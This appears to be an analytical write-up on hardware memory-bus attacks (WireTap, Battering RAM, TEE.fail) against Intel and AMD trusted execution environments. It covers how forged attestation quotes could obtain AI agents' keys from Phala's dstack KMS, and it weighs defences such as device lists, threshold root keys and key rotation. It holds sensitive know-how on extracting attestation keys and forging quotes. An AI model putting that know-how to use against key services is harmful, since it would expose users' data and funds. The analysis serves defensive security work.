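Three research projects exploited the same weakness in server memory encryption using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. An attacker can learn about the data by watching the encrypted traffic for repeated values, or exploit the repetition in other ways by redirecting memory addresses.

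| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Protection broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 |
| Main result | An SGX attestation key | Access to protected memory | An Intel provisioning certification key |
| Bearing on Phala | Its older SGX network | None reported | All applications that rely on dstack |

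SEV-SNP is AMD's equivalent of TDX. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM's interposer, and the cost figure comes from KU Leuven. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack affects systems with DDR4 memory. dstack's TDX servers use the newer DDR5, so TEE.fail is the attack that matters most to an agent on dstack.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts. The machine they extracted the key from had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so the firmware check in dstack's backend would have accepted it. With the key, they could forge quotes for SGX and TDX and break TDX's guarantees for every application that relied on dstack. They demonstrated this on two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for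 a language model. Both passed attestation, including NVIDIA's GPU attestation, while running with no TEE protection.

The poster does not report taking keys from Phala's live KMS. It shows that a quote alone is not enough evidence for releasing keys, but whether a forger could have obtained a particular agent's keys depends on what else the KMS required.

An attacker who has copied the provisioning certification key no longer needs the interposer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment on an Ethereum research forum, puts the TEE.fail attack at about 15 minutes. A short visit to a server could therefore let an attacker forge quotes until Intel revoked the key or the KMS stopped accepting that server.

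### The replies from Intel, AMD and Phala

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by repeating its 2021 position that its memory encryption does not cover physical attacks of this kind. It planned no CVE, the public identifier that vulnerabilities normally receive. It recommended an integrity mode, available on some newer processors, that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms the new research covers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope and announces no mitigations.

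No software update can remove the weakness. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot use microcode to change how existing processors encrypt memory. A repair would need new hardware, so existing servers will stay vulnerable. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did not encrypt deterministically, but it supported only 512 MB of protected memory, compared with up to 1 TB on servers.

After WireTap, Phala (2025) announced on 30 September that it was shutting down its SGX machines and moving to TDX, which it described as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later, TEE.fail broke TDX. The move also left SGX in the system, because an Intel-supplied SGX enclave certifies the keys for TDX quotes.

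Phala also argued that WireTap had not affected its network, because only a restricted group of gatekeepers held the master key and no gatekeeper had joined since deployment. This argument is sound for the master key, but it does not cover the keys of individual applications, which ordinary worker machines received.

On the day of the TEE.fail disclosure, Phala (2025) told its cloud customers that there was "no feasible path" for the attack because its servers were in guarded data centres with biometric access and video surveillance. These measures help prevent strangers from tampering with Phala's servers. However, a forger can use a key from their own server, so the measures protect an agent only if the KMS also refuses machines from elsewhere. Phala also wrote that customers can verify that workloads run only on listed processors, but verifying the genuine agent does not stop the KMS from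 releasing keys to a forger.

Phala's reply to TEE.fail also conflicts with its own threat model. *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* classes the cloud platform as untrusted and relies on the TEE to keep the platform's staff from accessing memory. TEE.fail removes that protection against anyone who can open the server, so under Phala's reply customers have to trust the platform's staff.

### Secret Network's shared seed

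All of Secret Network's validators, the machines that process its private transactions, hold the same secret in their enclaves and derive the network's other keys from it. In 2022, academic researchers used a flaw in Intel's processors to extract this secret, known as the consensus seed, from a machine they controlled. With it, they could decrypt the private transactions on the public blockchain, including those from before the attack. Replacing the seed could protect only later transactions.

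The design remained vulnerable to new attacks. WireTap joined Secret's test network with a forged quote and received its consensus seed. Chuang and colleagues then obtained the network's master key by extracting a node's private key from its enclave. Better quote verification would not have stopped this attack, because it involved no forgery.

dstack's simple duplication has the same weakness. It does expose less to the public, because an agent's encrypted disk is on a server rather than on a blockchain. But a thief with the root keys would also get every agent's wallet, which makes the potential loss greater than the loss of privacy at Secret Network.

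### Lists of permitted processors

An agent's owner can use the app contract to limit the agent to certain devices, which is probably their most useful defence today. Intel's certificate for a provisioning certification key identifies the processor, so a forger who has extracted a key from their own server cannot use it to impersonate one of the allowed devices. This holds only if the KMS takes the device's identity from Intel's certificate and not from a value that the requesting machine supplies.

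If the owner has called `setAllowAnyDevice`, a key from any TDX server in the world is enough to request the agent's keys.

A device list offers no protection against somebody with access to a listed server. They could forge quotes in that server's name, or try to read the agent's keys from memory, as TEE.fail did at Secret. If a hosting company sells a server that is still listed, the buyer has time to extract its key and present it to the KMS. Owners should remove a device before it leaves the data centre, and under a timelock they would have to start days earlier.

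The app contract's list does not protect the root key either, because a forged KMS node would not check it. The KMS needs its own list of machines allowed to hold the root key.

### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

A device list shows which processor made a request, but somebody still has to establish where that processor is, because an ordinary quote contains no evidence of its location. Flashbots notes that an attestation looks the same whether the server is in a large cloud provider's data centre or in a garage.

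Three methods try to supply the missing evidence:

- The Proof of Cloud alliance, which Phala supports, sends people to verify that a provider controls particular hardware.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets a server's operator sign a statement that it controls the platform behind a quote. If the operator resets the platform to its factory state, the identifier changes and old statements become invalid.
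- Data Center Execution Assurance, which its designers summarise in *Mind the Gap*, combines evidence from the chip maker with evidence from the data centre's operator. It links the processor to a security chip that the operator vouches for, and is meant to work even if the host's software is malicious.

None of these was ready to protect dstack agents in general when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared. Its writer works at Ritual, which uses dstack, and so has a stake in the subject but also experience of the system. Intel had published a specification but not the tools to use it. Proof of Cloud offered only human inspection, and the public could not yet query its hardware register or check it from a smart contract. Phala's claim in October 2025 that anyone could confirm the physical location of every node through Proof of Cloud seems to have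 been premature.

Even a perfect location proof would leave the data centre's operator able to attack. An employee with access to the machines could carry in an interposer, though other staff might notice. A government could also compel the operator to cooperate and forbid it to tell customers. One forum reader asked whether the advice meant that TEEs don't work and people should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The writer answered that the attacks require physical access to the hardware, so relying on a well-guarded building is the consistent response for now. That is reasonable for many businesses, but it is a weaker guarantee than a developer's claim that nobody can reach an agent's keys.

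Location also matters less if an attack needs no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the root seed of the keys those chips use to sign attestations. The attack does not affect Phala's TDX servers, but a KMS that accepted EPYC Milan machines could receive false attestations from a chip that had never left a guarded building.

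### Splitting the root key across different hardware

When every node holds a full copy of the key, adding a different type of processor only gives an attacker another target. With a threshold scheme whose nodes are in separate data centres, a physical attacker has to get into t buildings, and a software flaw in one processor type should expose only the nodes that use it. Mixing Intel and AMD processors helps less against interposers, because TEE.fail worked on both.

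The nodes must still be careful about whom they admit. If they accept any valid quote, one person with several forged identities could collect t shares. They must also be careful about whom they send keys to, because honest nodes that accept a forged quote will jointly derive the agent's key and send it to the forger, even if no one has learned the root key.

The table shows what an attacker could still do under each defence, assuming the KMS applies the defence to both applications and KMS nodes and otherwise relies on quotes.

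| Attacker | Device list | Location proof | Threshold root key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with their own TDX server | Refused | Refused | Can get an agent's keys |
| An intruder at one permitted server | Can get keys in that server's name | Can get keys in that server's name | Can get an agent's keys, and one share if the server is a KMS node |
| A company that hosts t KMS nodes | Can get the root key | Can get the root key | Can get the root key |

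An agent's owner would therefore want both a device list and a root key divided among nodes, with no single company hosting enough nodes to reach the threshold.

### Rotation by epoch

None of these defences protects a key that has already leaked, and the owner may not know that it has. Zhou and colleagues call detecting TEE compromises a fundamental challenge. They suggest, among other things, deploying decoy applications with known secrets and watching for any use of those secrets. An owner could do this with a small wallet that no honest program spends from, but it would not reveal a thief who stole only the real agent's keys.

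Regular rotation limits the damage even if no one notices the theft. Advancing the epoch from 7 to 8 gives the application a new key under the formula in Zhou and Yin's protocol draft.

Storage services could advance their epochs at different rates. After each change, the service re-encrypts the stored data and the application's machine erases the old key. The KMS can withhold the epoch 8 key from a suspect machine, which then still has the epoch 7 key but can't read new data. This revokes access better than removing a compose hash in dstack, which leaves a running agent with usable keys.

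Rotating keys by epoch gives limited protection. A thief who copied the disk during epoch 7 and has that epoch's key can read the copy forever, and one who has the root key can calculate the key for every epoch, past and future.

### Replacing the root key

If the root key may have leaked, the service has to generate a new one. Under Zhou and Yin's protocol, this immediately changes every key in the system, so an agent that restarted afterwards could not open its own disk. The 2025 dstack paper therefore adds a handover period in which the old and new root keys are both valid. Applications re-encrypt their data under keys from the new root, and the KMS then destroys the old root key.

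The procedure is workable for a disk, but it is slow because the agent has to generate a new data key and re-encrypt the whole disk. The agent could replace just the disk key within seconds, since that key only encrypts LUKS's own data key. But a thief who had already opened a copy of the disk would know the data key and could read anything written with it later.

The handover also has to end at the right time. If it ends while an agent is switched off, the agent loses its old keys, but the thief's copies still work. If it goes on for months, the old KMS may keep giving old keys to anyone with a forged quote. Before the handover begins, the operators must fix the vulnerability that leaked the key, or the thief can request the new keys as well.

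### Why a wallet is harder to replace than a disk key

An agent can re-encrypt its disk under a new key, but it can't change the key that controls an ordinary Ethereum wallet's address.

Suppose a forger has obtained the wallet key of the agent that holds 50,000 dollars. The agent creates a new wallet under a new root key and then has to:

1. send its money and tokens from the old address to the new one, while it still has the old key
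2. replace the old address in every contract that gives it a special role or accepts its signature
3. ask users who allowed the old address to spend from their wallets to cancel that permission
4. publish the new address with evidence that it belongs to the same agent.

The thief can sign too, so whoever gets a transaction into a block first takes the money. Version 1 of the agent would lose because its limit of 100 dollars a day per recipient also applies to its own new wallet. The transfer would take 500 days, while the thief could take everything in one payment. A new version without the limit would need approval from the signers and 72 hours in the timelock.

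The developer could instead write an exemption into version 1 that allows unlimited transfers to a wallet derived from whatever new root key the KMS contract announces. This would speed up the rescue, but it would also let the contract's owner steal the agent's money by announcing a root key they already knew, waiting for the agent to transfer its funds, and calculating the new wallet's key. To prevent this, the agent would have to verify that an approved KMS build had generated the new root key inside a TEE, and a forged quote could defeat that check too.

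Even after the money has moved, the thief with the old key can still spend anything that people later send to the old address, use permissions that nobody cancelled, and sign messages as the agent. The old signature chain still leads to the old root's public key, so verifiers have to learn that they should no longer accept it.

An agent can avoid some of this by keeping its money in a contract wallet such as a Safe, which keeps the same address when its authorised signers change. But if the agent's key alone can replace the signers, a thief who has the key can do so first and lock the agent out. Requiring a second approval from independent people would prevent the thief from making the change alone, but it would also give those people some power over the wallet. A spending limit in the contract would also restrict the thief, as it would in NEAR's agent contract.

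### Which rotations dstack has, and who can start them

An agent can already get a new wallet by calling `getKey` with a different path. That helps if a faulty program has leaked one wallet key. It doesn't help after a forged quote, because the KMS releases the application signing key, from which the forger can calculate the key for every path. Only a key from a different parent will then do:

| What leaked | New path | New app_id, same root key | New root key |
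|---|---|---|---|
| One wallet key | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The application signing key | No help | Helps | Helps |
| The root signing key | No help | No help | Helps |

*KMS and Key Delivery* states that keys "can be rotated by updating the derivation inputs", but the formulas published for the running system include no epoch that could be advanced to rotate them. A developer can change the instance_id to get a new disk key, or deploy the agent under a new app_id to change all its keys, but neither change moves the agent's data or money.

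Zhou and colleagues present both a refresh of the root key's shares and a full replacement of the root key as features that dstack supports. A share refresh requires a root key that is split into shares, and there is no public evidence that Phala's live service has one. The forum post *TEE-Bound VRF with Hardware-Agnostic Key Management*, about a service that produces random numbers with dstack's KMS, lists only "Backup TEE Nodes(MPC in the future)" under key rotation. A backup node restores the same key after a failure, so it does not rotate the key.

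The root key could be replaced without dividing it, but Phala appears to have published no command, contract function or guide for doing so with a handover, so for now this seems to be only a design. In practice, an owner can instead move each agent to a second KMS, using code that the agent's developer prepared in advance.

According to the paper, a rotation can begin only through the governance contract. For the KMS that Lit Protocol uses on Base, two of the three signers of Phala's Safe could presumably start one. The owner of an app contract could not force a change of root key, even with strong evidence of a leak, and could at most move the agent elsewhere. Starting a rotation publicly also warns the thief, who might have been waiting for the wallet to fill and now has a reason to empty it at once. An agent should therefore move its money before the contract announces the rotation, which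 is possible only if the new wallet's key does not depend on the root key that the rotation will create.
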